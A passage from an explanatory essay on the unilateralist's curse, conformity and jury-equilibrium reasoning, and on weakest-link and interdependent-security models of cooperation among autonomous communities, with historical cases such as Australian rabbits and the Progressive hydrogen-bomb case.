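With good acts, by contrast, adding communities makes a mistake less likely. If V is +1, each community has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the act, but the group misses out only if every community does so. With five communities, the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. Whether it is better to have more communities therefore depends on what kinds of proposals come up. If half have a V of +1 and half a V of −1, one community deciding alone would gain an average of 0.34 per proposal, more than five communities under the single-actor rule (0.21)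 or ten (0.09). If nine proposals in ten were good, however, one community would gain 0.74 and five would gain 0.84.

### Honest and unbiased agents

Removing selfish people from power would not eliminate the curse, because every agent in the model already wants what is best for all. According to the working paper, a self-interested agent can also go wrong because its interest differs from the common good or because it overestimates what it stands to gain.

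In the model, communities act too often even when their estimates are unbiased. Errors are as likely to be too low as too high, and the average community judges the act correctly. Optimism would make harmful acts more likely, but Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because it would affect even a single decision-maker. Pessimism can offset the curse for a while, but the risk still rises with each extra community. If every estimate were 1 too low, at least one of five communities would go ahead with the V = −1 act only 11 per cent of the time instead of 58. Better information helps more reliably because halving the typical error has the same effect on that act without making people reject good ones.

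Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. According to that theorem, if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their judgements are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The average of independent estimates also becomes more reliable. If five communities pooled their estimates of an act with a V of −1 and followed the average, they would go ahead with it only 1.3 per cent of the time. Under the single-actor rule, the highest estimate decides, and it tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows. For the same act, the highest of two estimates is −0.4 on average, the highest of five is +0.2 and the highest of ten is +0.5. Ten communities know more between them than two do, but they make a worse decision because they don't combine what they know, for example by voting.

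The curse is strongest for acts that nobody can undo, but it also affects reversible ones. Reversing a mistake takes resources, and much of the damage may occur before anyone notices. Communities that disagree might also keep undoing each other's work, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to a tug of war.

### Spoilers

The curse has an opposite, in which a single member, called a spoiler, can stop something that the others rightly want. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a Norse myth in which Hel, goddess of the underworld, agrees to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. They also mention treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them.

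The same mathematics applies when any one community can block a beneficial act. If the act has a V of +1 and each of five communities has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one would block it 58 per cent of the time. Harmful acts would almost never get through, since all five communities would have to misjudge them.

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. The Soviet Union blocked new UN members in the Council's early years, and more recently the United States has blocked criticism of Israel, while Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some of these vetoes presumably served national interests, but suggest that others reflected honest disagreement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements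 by saying the resolution would hinder peace talks. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of veto this was, because a government acting in its own interest would probably give a similar reason.

Armstrong notes that agents who can each start a project should lower their estimates of its benefit, while agents who can each block it should raise them. Under the principle of conformity proposed by Bostrom and colleagues, people in either position should act alone less often.

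### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples, and regard the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one of the clearer cases of harm. In their account, Australia had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have brought some. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

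Genetic research supports the claim that one man's decision was enough to cause Australia's rabbit invasion. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared DNA from 187 wild and domestic rabbits from Australasia, Britain and France. They found that 57 of the 62 from mainland Australia belonged to a single group, which they traced to south-west England, where Austin's family had caught the animals. His 24 rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Within six years he reported killing 20,000 on his estate, and rabbits now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year. In *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), a University of Cambridge press release, Alves said that the actions of "just one person, or a few people" can devastate an environment.

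But the same research is evidence against the idea that Austin was the only person to release rabbits while many others decided against it. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 earlier importations of rabbits to mainland Australia, beginning with five that arrived in Sydney in 1788. Settlers released at least 30 per cent of these into the wild. Most died out or failed to spread, probably because they were domestic animals. Austin's were partly wild and better able to survive in the bush. By then, farmers had also cleared land and killed predators, which made the country easier to invade.

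Austin therefore had seventy years of evidence that rabbits were harmless, and most of his neighbours would probably have agreed with him, so a vote might well have approved the shipment. The history looks more like the island's jamming gates, where each release carried a small chance of disaster and the risk grew with the number of releases. Austin's motives do not fit the model well either. He wanted rabbits to hunt on his own estate, and the working paper's source for the remark about their doing little harm is a 2007 magazine article.

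### The hydrogen bomb article

The motives in the other main example fit the model better. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's editors believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about weapons. The government sued to stop publication, and in March Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin banned the technical parts of the article (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

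Both sides told the judge they were defending the public good. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was totally convinced that publication would benefit the United States, and the Secretary of State said it would spread thermonuclear weapons. After reading the experts' statements, the judge concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could hold opposite opinions. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry, but it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He ruled for the government because a mistaken restriction of press freedom could be corrected later, unlike a nuclear war.

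In June 1979, a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* kept the ban on the magazine's article in place, even though the government had mistakenly left secret reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. The magazine published the article that November.

The record doesn't show that V, the value of publication, was negative, and Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to judge. They say that only about four governments knew the mechanism and that each had decided not to reveal it. This is weak evidence that publication was a bad idea, because each country with the bomb (the judge counted five) had military reasons to keep its secret, whatever it thought was best for the world.

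The number of people able to reveal the secret was also much larger than four or five. *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together without being one of the secret's original keepers. Knoll told MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries. The newspaper published its articles in the spring, although the judge found them too speculative to count as a disclosure. When the risk is that information gets out, N is the number of people who could work it out, and nobody has a list of them.

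Bostrom and colleagues add an earlier nuclear case in which one man first chose secrecy and then disclosure. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His silence protected the secret only until he changed his mind, and any other physicist who had noticed the same possibility could also have revealed it.

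### Where the curse matters most

If the model applied everywhere, the world would be in constant chaos. Armstrong calls the paper's argument true, and notes that if most cities could afford to release aerosols, one of them almost certainly would. But he thinks a single city is very unlikely to do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Governments usually settle such matters through long negotiations, in which they share information and compare their estimates. This weakens the curse, even though they designed the process for other purposes.

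Some activities can benefit from too much optimism. Most new businesses fail, but their founders bear most of the loss, and an economy needs people willing to try ideas that the majority thinks worthless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because others can still stop the drug if later trials find a problem.

Armstrong therefore thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers pointed to internal reviews, reviews by scientists with similar priorities, and the value of knowledge. Those reviews suit ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for an accident that could spread around the world.

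## The case that communities can restrain themselves

The calculation of the unilateralist's curse above assumes that each community acts whenever its own estimate of an act's value is above zero, without asking why nobody else has acted. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call such agents naive. If this reasoning causes the curse, communities could change it and stay independent, without a central authority to stop them. This would help only with well-meant mistakes, the kind that e measures. Better reasoning doesn't keep a virus from leaking out of a laboratory or change the mind of someone who wants a catastrophe.

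### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for agents who want what is best for everyone. An agent in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if all agents did the same. The group could then expect neither too many initiatives nor too few, so the principle still allows communities to act. It doesn't specify how they should reach this balance, but Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways. Communities can share what they know, correct their own estimates, or keep their opinions but defer to the group when they act.

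The most obvious way for communities to restrain themselves is to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But talks take time and money, and a community may not know who else is able to act. The information can also be dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They cannot consult every laboratory that might make the same discovery without telling all of them how to make the virus.

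Talking may also fail to produce agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational agents must agree if they start from the same beliefs and all know one another's conclusions, but governments start from different beliefs and often conceal their conclusions. People who have read the same briefing still disagree about whether a project is worth the risk.

### Raising the threshold

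A community can allow for the curse without talking to anyone, just as a careful company allows for the winner's curse when it bids for an oil tract. The company asks what the tract would be worth if its bid won, since winning would mean that every rival valued the tract less. It therefore bids less than its experts think the tract is worth, a practice auction theorists call bid shading.

A community can likewise ask what an act is worth given that no other community favours it. It can ignore cases where another community would act anyway, because its own choice then changes nothing.

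Suppose two communities both start out believing that V, the act's true value, follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each then estimates V, with errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. One community's estimate is +0.3. Because values near zero are the most common, its best guess from that estimate alone is half as large, +0.15, and the act looks worth doing. But its choice matters only if the other community has declined. If the other declines whenever its own estimate is below 0.54, then its refusal lowers the first community's best guess to about −0.1, and the first should decline too. If the first community's estimate were exactly 0.54, its best guess after the other's refusal would be zero.

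Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold T for any number of communities. It is the T that gives the highest average, over all the values V might have, of

V × [1 − F(T − V)^N],

where the part in brackets is the chance that at least one of N communities has an estimate above T. The answer is 0 for one community, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four communities using a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody goes ahead with an act whose V is −1 falls from 49.9 per cent to 8.8. The price is that the four now miss an act whose V is +1 about 6 per cent of the time, where naive communities would almost never miss it.

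Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could follow this method in practice. A community would have to know roughly how many others could act, how reliable their estimates are, and that they are using the same threshold. It would also have to put the value of something like a new pathogen experiment on a single numerical scale.

### Deferring in action

The last route Bostrom and colleagues describe, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", requires less of people's reasoning. Members of the group keep their own beliefs but let the group, or somebody in it, decide what to do.

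Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to carry out an initiative may do so, and should do so if he thinks it worthwhile. Nations could use the longest coastline instead. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule makes the decision depend on one estimate instead of the highest of many. The chance of going ahead with a harmful act is therefore e, however large N becomes. For an act whose V is −1, it is 15.9 per cent whether there are five communities or a hundred. Nobody needs to communicate as long as everyone knows who is tallest. The same approach works for blocking an initiative if only the tallest person may block it.

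Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the rule's drawbacks. It gives the group no protection if the tallest member is biased or foolish, and people are very unlikely to accept it. It also makes no use of what the other members know, as the comparison of methods for four communities below shows. The figures are average gains per proposal when V follows the same bell curve as before.

| How four communities decide | Average gain per proposal |
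|---|---|
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 0.23 |
| Only the tallest decides | 0.28 |
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 1 | 0.33 |
| All four act on the average of their estimates | 0.36 |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0.40 |

Four naive communities do worse than one community alone, which would gain the same 0.28 as the tallest. But four cautious communities do better than one, even without communicating, because at least one of them will usually estimate the value of a very good act at above 1. In this model, several communities can be safer than a single decision-maker if all of them are careful.

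Bostrom and colleagues also suggest rules that people might accept more readily. A community could hold a vote among those able to act. Where no vote is possible, it could imagine one, and go ahead only if it thinks most of the others would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but an imagined vote will still hold back some enthusiasts, as long as they realise their enthusiasm is unusual.

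Communities could also defer to laws and customs that already discourage acting alone. In the early 2000s two studies, one on mousepox and one on building poliovirus from chemicals, led some people to fear that journals were helping makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, and Bostrom and colleagues say only that it may have helped. They also warn that if scientists in different countries each defer to their own country's laws, the most permissive laws set the limit for all of them.

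Proponents' best historical example of a group creating a new procedure for itself began in mid-1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. No government had ordered the pause. But the scientists belonged to one profession, worked mostly in one country, and had to stop for less than a year, after which they could expect to return to their work. A permanent ban among rival states would require much more restraint.

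### Why acting on one's own judgement is not an equilibrium

Game theory gives a reason to think sensible communities would restrain themselves even without a rule. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If it is not an equilibrium for every community to follow the naive strategy, a community that understood its position would abandon that strategy.

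The argument comes from the study of juries. Suppose a jury must be unanimous to convict, so that any juror can bring about an acquittal alone. A juror's vote then makes a difference only if everyone else has voted to convict. If the others are voting honestly, their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who would otherwise think the defendant innocent may reasonably vote to convict. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that when jurors reason this way, the unanimity rule may produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and larger juries may convict the innocent more often than smaller ones.

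*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, applies the same reasoning to the scientists with the airborne HIV. Beforehand, publishing the paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each scientist independently forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, which is right with probability a. They all want the same outcome, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding. The argument applies equally well to communities, with e = 1 − a.

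Suppose there are 15 communities, each 75 per cent accurate, and all of them publish whenever their impression is favourable. If publication is bad, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7 per cent. Now take a community with a favourable impression and ask when its decision matters. It matters only if the other 14 have kept silent, which under this strategy means that all 14 have unfavourable impressions. The chance that publication is good is then

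1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(N − 2)),

which is about one in 1.6 million. So the community should keep silent too, against its own impression. The result is below one half whenever N is at least three and a is between one half and 1, so for any such group the naive strategy is not an equilibrium.

Always keeping silent also fails. If all 15 communities do so, the others' silence gives no evidence of what they think, and a community with a favourable impression has only that impression to go on. The impression is right 75 per cent of the time, so the community should publish. This kind of reasoning keeps switching between publishing and silence until the communities leave part of the decision to chance.

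In the equilibrium that the essay works out, a community with an unfavourable impression never publishes, and one with a favourable impression publishes with probability r. With equal stakes,

r = (1 − k) / (a − (1 − a)k), where k = ((1 − a) / a)^(1/(N − 1)).

For the 15 communities, r is about 14.5 per cent. At that rate, it is three times as likely that the other 14 all stay silent if publication is bad as if it is good. A favourable impression is three times as likely if publication is good as if it is bad, so the two pieces of evidence cancel. A community with a favourable impression therefore has no reason to prefer either publishing or staying silent.

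The next table compares this equilibrium with naive behaviour for communities that are 75 per cent accurate.

| Communities (N) | Harmful act happens, naive | Harmful act happens, equilibrium | Good act missed, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 43.7% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 42.3% | 19.0% |

Harmful acts still happen far more often than they would with a single community, but beyond a handful the number of communities hardly matters. Each newcomer makes the others a little more cautious, and the two effects nearly offset each other. As N grows without limit, the chance that a harmful act happens approaches

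1 − ((1 − a) / a)^((1 − a)/(2a − 1)),

and the chance that the group misses a good one approaches

((1 − a) / a)^(a/(2a − 1)).

At 75 per cent accuracy these are 42.3 and 19.2 per cent, and at 90 per cent accuracy they are 24 and 8.4.

If a harmful act is c times as bad as a missed opportunity, (1 − a)/a becomes c(1 − a)/a in both formulas. With a at 75 per cent and c at 2, the first limit falls to 18 per cent and the second rises to 54, so the group misses more than half of all good acts. Once c reaches 3, these communities never act. They would be right not to, because even a lone community with that accuracy would lose at least as much from its mistakes as it gained. For an act that might cause a global catastrophe, c would be very large. If it were 1,000, a community would need to be more than 99.9 per cent accurate before it had any reason to act. Careful communities would therefore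 cause almost no catastrophes of this kind, but they would also give up nearly every benefit that carried such a risk. This reasoning would not restrain a community that wrongly believed it was accurate enough.

Even at the equilibrium, the 15 communities are wrong 30 per cent of the time, averaged over good and harmful proposals. Any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, and a simple majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The essay calls rational unilateralists "rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

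In the earlier model, the cautious communities did better than a lone decision-maker because estimates could take any value and each community could act only on a very favourable one. In this model, all favourable impressions are alike, so a community that gets one can only hold back at random, and it does so just as often when the act is excellent as when it is harmful.

The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, no agent can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. But where that strategy leaves a choice to chance, a single agent can set the odds however it likes without changing the expected result. If one community published on every favourable impression while the other 14 kept to 14.5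 per cent, the expected result would be the same, so that community would have no particular reason to be careful. If all 15 came to publish on 30 per cent of favourable impressions, the chance of a harmful publication would rise from 43 per cent to 69 per cent.

Armstrong adds that agents with different roles, as under the tallest-decides rule, might do better than agents who all follow the same strategy. Under this rule the 15 communities are wrong 25 per cent of the time, and none of them has a reason to break it. A shorter community with a favourable impression can affect the result only if the tallest has an unfavourable one, and then the two impressions cancel out because they are equally reliable.

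### Institutions that already restrain people

Armstrong, replying to Bostrom and colleagues in 2016, finds a different reason for hope in the long negotiations by which governments already settle most such matters, which don't require anyone to calculate thresholds. He cites the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's argument that a society's institutions and traditions hold collective wisdom and restrain dangerous tendencies. Armstrong says that even without going as far as Burke, one can see that institutions adapt to past problems and take steps to prevent them from recurring. Courts, markets, party politics and universities even make good use of biased or badly informed people by setting them against one another.

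Armstrong makes exceptions for extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is lead in petrol. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to catch pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care. Companies today have the same duty wherever regulators are corrupt, badly managed or influenced by the industry they regulate. New technologies may have no rules at all. Armstrong thinks a small company can worry less, since a government can probably ban its product later. A very large company can put a popular but harmful product into so many hands at once that a ban is unlikely to succeed, so it should not rely on its own first judgement. In 2016, he placed future artificial intelligence in all three categories.

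These exceptions make the case much less reassuring about global catastrophes. Institutions learn from earlier failures, but there may be no earlier failure to learn from before a global disaster. The negotiations Armstrong describes are also not purely voluntary, since they continue until all the powerful parties accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the few weaker parties who still object are overruled. An archipelago like Kukathas's, which has no hierarchy of authority, would have to develop this practice before it could rely on it.

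### What self-restraint requires

All the calculations assume that communities want the same thing. But some of the communities that Nozick and Kukathas have in mind exist because their members want different things. With the same evidence, one community may think an act is good while another thinks it is terrible, and then the first can learn very little from the second's refusal to act.

Communities that agree about the outcome may still disagree about whom to trust with it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the value of an act doesn't depend on who carries it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the developer's identity matters, because each developer believes its own system is less likely to end in ruin than its rival's. The worse a developer thinks ruin would be, the sooner it is willing to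 deploy to beat its rival, even though its own safety research falls short. A planner acting for society as a whole would deploy only if the expected gain to everyone outweighed the expected harm from ruin. Raising one's threshold for acting makes sense if nobody else would act, but these developers expect that a rival will.

Communities also need to start with similar beliefs. If a government thinks its neighbours refuse a technology on religious grounds, it will not treat their refusal as evidence of danger. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 working paper that real agents will probably differ in their starting beliefs and draw on overlapping information, and that a model allowing for this would be far more complex. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives the point less weight, arguing that a community which knows the others are well informed has reason to hesitate even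 if their starting beliefs differ from its own.

Finally, a community has to realise that it is in a unilateralist situation and have some idea of how many others are in it too. Some people do allow for their position once they understand it. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many subjects under a unanimity rule voted against their own private evidence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But those subjects knew the size of their group. If each of the 15 communities believed that only three could publish, each would publish 70 per cent of the time when its impression was favourable, and the chance of a harmful publication would be 94 per cent, almost as high as if none had been cautious. The others' silence also counts as evidence against an act only if they have considered it and turned it down. When a technology is new, they may not have thought of the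 act, and the first community to have the idea cannot easily tell whether they have.

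## The case that weakest-link problems encourage cooperation

A community may turn down every doubtful project and still endanger the others by running a laboratory badly or neglecting its vaccination programme. Preventing this takes steady, costly effort. Economists have often been more hopeful that communities will make such an effort than that they will cut pollution, because a community that neglects its part of a weakest-link defence lowers its own safety along with everyone else's.

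### Why matching the others pays

When contributions to a shared good add up, each community is tempted to free-ride by enjoying the good while others pay for it. Suppose three communities share the same air, and cutting one unit of pollution costs the community that does it 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of the three. The cut is worth 1.8 in total, but the community that pays for it gets back only 0.6, so none of them cuts pollution.

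On Hirshleifer's island, the lowest section of dyke determines how well everyone is protected, so a community gains nothing by free-riding. Suppose each community can build its section 0, 1 or 2 metres high. Each metre costs the builder 1, and each metre of protection is worth 3 to every community. The table gives one community's payoff.

| Height of its own section | Others' lowest section is 0 m | Others' lowest section is 1 m | Others' lowest section is 2 m |
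|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 m | −2 | 1 | 4 |

In every column, the community does best by matching the lowest section the others build. Each metre above that level wastes 1, and each metre below it saves 1 but loses 3 in protection. The game therefore has three equilibria, with everyone building 0, 1 or 2 metres, and every community prefers the one where everyone builds 2 metres.

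Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, proved a general version. Each community has a height it would choose if it could set one height for the whole island. Any common height from zero up to the lowest of these is an equilibrium, and each equilibrium is better for everybody than those below it. Unlike an agreement to cut pollution, an agreement to build 2 metres in the example needs no enforcement, because nobody gains by breaking it.

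### Trusting the others to build

The communities still have to reach the best equilibrium, and a community that builds 2 metres while another builds nothing loses 2. If the choice is between 2 metres and none, building is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others build is above one third. If the others choose independently, a community must be more than 88 per cent sure that each will build when there are nine others, and almost 99 per cent sure when there are 99.

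Even slight doubt about how much cooperation is needed can rule out the good equilibrium. In *Pandemic Policy in a Global Game* (Heijmans and Moura, 2023), regions can each pay to fight a disease but don't know exactly how many must do so to control it. Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate. A region that thinks the disease is beyond control won't try. A region with a slightly more hopeful estimate may not try either, because its neighbours may have given up, and the same reasoning can deter regions that are more hopeful still. Heijmans and Moura conclude that only one equilibrium remains, in which the regions sometimes let a pandemic happen although all of them would gain by preventing it.

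If N identical regions must all act, effort is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than N times the cost. A region on the borderline between acting and not acting doesn't know whether its estimate is more or less hopeful than the others', so it treats every number of other participants, from none to N − 1, as equally likely. The chance that all the others act is therefore 1/N. On the island, 2 metres of dyke are worth 6 and cost 2, so two communities would build but four would not. Preventing a global catastrophe could easily be worth a hundred times the cost of the precautions, unless communities think the catastrophe very unlikely.

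Heijmans and Moura suggest that regions hand the decision to a common authority that would make them act, with the transfer binding only if enough other regions sign too. A region that signs then risks nothing if too few others join. This suits autonomous communities better than ordinary enforcement does, since each gives up one decision voluntarily.

### Communities that want different levels of safety

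Cornes and Hartley's result also covers communities that differ. Suppose the island has a port, a town and a fishing village, and a section h metres high costs h²/2 to build. Each metre of protection is worth 4 to the port, 3 to the town and 1 to the village, which has less to lose. If each could set one height for everybody, the port would choose 4 metres, the town 3 and the village 1. In the best equilibrium, all three therefore build to 1 metre, with payoffs of 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5.

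If all three built to 2 metres, the payoffs would be 6, 4 and 0. The port and the town would gain 4 between them and the village would lose 0.5, so they could pay the village to build higher and all three would be better off.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, ask which treaties would last if any member could leave at any time. Parties that are alike don't need a treaty, because they can reach the best level of protection without one. If the parties differ and make no payments to each other, a treaty achieves nothing, because the party that wants the least protection would leave any treaty that required more. With payments, differences between the parties can help, because those that want more protection have a reason to pay the others.

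In an earlier version of the paper, *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of anything left over. A treaty can therefore hold only if its total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving on its own. The table applies this test to three versions of the island.

| Heights the three communities would choose | Total payoff with no treaty | Total payoff if all three join | Sum of what each could get by leaving | Does the treaty hold? |
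|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port 4 m, two villages 1 m each | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Port 4 m, town 3 m, village 1 m | 6.5 | 10.7 | 10.9 | No |
| Two ports 4 m each, village 1 m | 7.5 | 13.5 | 14.3 | No |

With one port and two villages, the wall drops back to 1 metre if anybody leaves, so nobody can leave and keep the benefit. With a port, a town and a village, the port will still find it worthwhile to pay the village to build to 2.5 metres if the town leaves, so the town can enjoy the higher wall without contributing to the payment. The port would also prefer the town to pay, so the free-rider problem has moved from building the wall to paying the village.

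The table fits Caparrós and Finus's general findings. Treaties tend to hold where most parties want little protection and a few want much more, and even a treaty that includes everyone can hold. But where such differences make a treaty hold, the gains from cooperation tend to be small. On the island, the treaty that holds adds 1.5 to the total payoff, while a treaty between two ports and a village would add 6.

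### Hidden costs

The discussion so far has assumed that each community knows what protection costs the others. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) drops that assumption. Its example is a group of countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to the least guarded source. Each country knows its own costs but can only guess at the others'. It therefore holds back a little, since some of its effort would be wasted if another country did less, and the others hold back further because they expect this.

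In one version of the model, expected protection is 1 − N × (average cost). Protection ranges from 0, which a country with a cost of 1 would choose, to 1, which a country with no costs would choose. The table assumes that half of all countries have costs below 0.001, about one in fifteen has a cost above 0.5, and the average cost is one eleventh, or about 0.091.

| Countries (N) | Expected protection if everyone knows all the costs | Expected protection if costs are private |
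|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 67% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 11 | 48% | 0% |

Protection falls as a group grows even when costs are public, as in Varian's model of groups whose members' costs vary. If countries keep their costs secret, protection changes little with two countries, but with eleven there is none, although most of them could provide it almost for free.

Barbieri and Malueg show that the countries can fix this if each first announces its exact costs. They then all provide the level that the country with the highest costs wants. Lying doesn't help. A country that overstates its costs can only lower a level that it already finds too low, and if the country with the highest costs understated them, it would commit itself to more than it wants. But if countries can only signal whether conditions are broadly favourable, perhaps because the details are secret, they can't all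 be honest in equilibrium. A community that hides its weapons laboratories for security reasons may therefore make this kind of cooperation impossible.

### Between the minimum and the sum

The hopeful result also depends on protection exactly equaling the lowest effort, which isn't true of the weaker-link goods that Arce and Sandler found common between countries. Burnett's *Introductions of Invasive Species* (2006) treats keeping foreign pests out of a region as a weaker-link good, since inspections stricter than the laxest region's still do some good.

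Cornes and Hartley find that weaker-link games have a single equilibrium instead of a whole range. As the rule gets closer to a strict minimum, that equilibrium usually does not approach the best one. To see why, suppose N identical communities would each choose a wall of 4 metres for the whole island, with the same costs as before. Protection is now

Q = [(x₁^r + … + x_N^r) / N]^(1/r),

where r is negative and the formula approaches the minimum as r falls towards minus infinity. Under the strict minimum, a community that lowers its section by a centimetre costs itself a centimetre of protection. Under this softer rule, if all the sections are level, it loses only 1/N of a centimetre, so trimming pays. The others then trim their sections too, until each builds only 4/N metres. That is 2 metres with two communities and 40 centimetres with ten, however close the rule is to a strict minimum.

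Michael Brooks makes a different objection in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. He points out that in most of the usual examples people can also protect themselves. An islander could put his house on a mound and stop caring about the dyke. This objection matters less for harms that reach everybody, because people can't protect themselves individually.

### When others' carelessness weakens your own reason to be careful

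In the dyke model, safety is a height that people can measure. Many precautions instead lower the chance of an accident, such as maintaining the island's gates so they don't jam. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied precautions of this kind, using airline baggage as their main example. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected the bag.

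In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) consider two airlines that can each pay c to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has a chance p of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it checked in, and a chance q of passing a bomb to the other airline. An airline that is bombed loses L, and a second bombing adds nothing to its loss.

If the other airline screens, an airline that also screens pays c and one that doesn't expects to lose pL. Screening pays if

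c < pL.

If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that screens pays c and still expects to lose qL. An airline that doesn't screen expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. Screening pays if c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q).

The second limit is lower because screening is wasted whenever the other airline's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 20 per cent, q is 10 per cent, L is 1,000 and c is 185. The limits are 200 and 180, so each airline screens if the other does and not otherwise. Each expects to lose 185 in the equilibrium where both screen and 280 in the one where neither does.

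If screening cost 250, neither airline would screen, whatever the other did, though both would be better off if both screened. Mutual assurances can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, so the airlines would need a penalty or a binding agreement.

The number of careless parties matters more when a single failure can harm everyone. A bomb explodes only once, so it is less likely to hit any particular airline when there are more of them. If nine other airlines don't screen, screening is still worthwhile for the tenth at any cost up to about 181. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network. With k careless neighbours, protecting a computer is worthwhile only if the cost c is less than pL(1 − q)^k. With the same figures and nine careless neighbours, the limit is 77, and it falls towards zero as the number of careless neighbours grows.

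A global harm spreads like the virus, and since every trigger reaches everyone, q equals p. If each of 100 communities has a p of 1 per cent per century, a community that reduced its own p to zero would still face a 63 per cent chance of disaster per century from the other 99. Its precautions are therefore worth only 37 per cent of what they would be if the others were safe. This effect is much weaker than on the dyke, where one missing section makes everyone else's work useless.

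### Tipping

If each secure member gives the others more reason to invest, a few may be enough to get the rest to do so, which economists call tipping. In a network of ten with the same p, q and L, suppose security costs 100. By the formula above, it is worth 106 to a member with six careless neighbours and 96 to one with seven. If nobody is secure, each member has nine careless neighbours, so nobody invests.

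Suppose an outsider pays to secure three members. Each of the other seven then has at most six careless neighbours, so investing is worthwhile for them. Once everyone is secure, security is worth 200 to each member, so the three will keep paying for it after the subsidy ends. Securing only two members would not have led any of the others to invest. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, prove that the smallest group able to tip the others into investing is also the cheapest.

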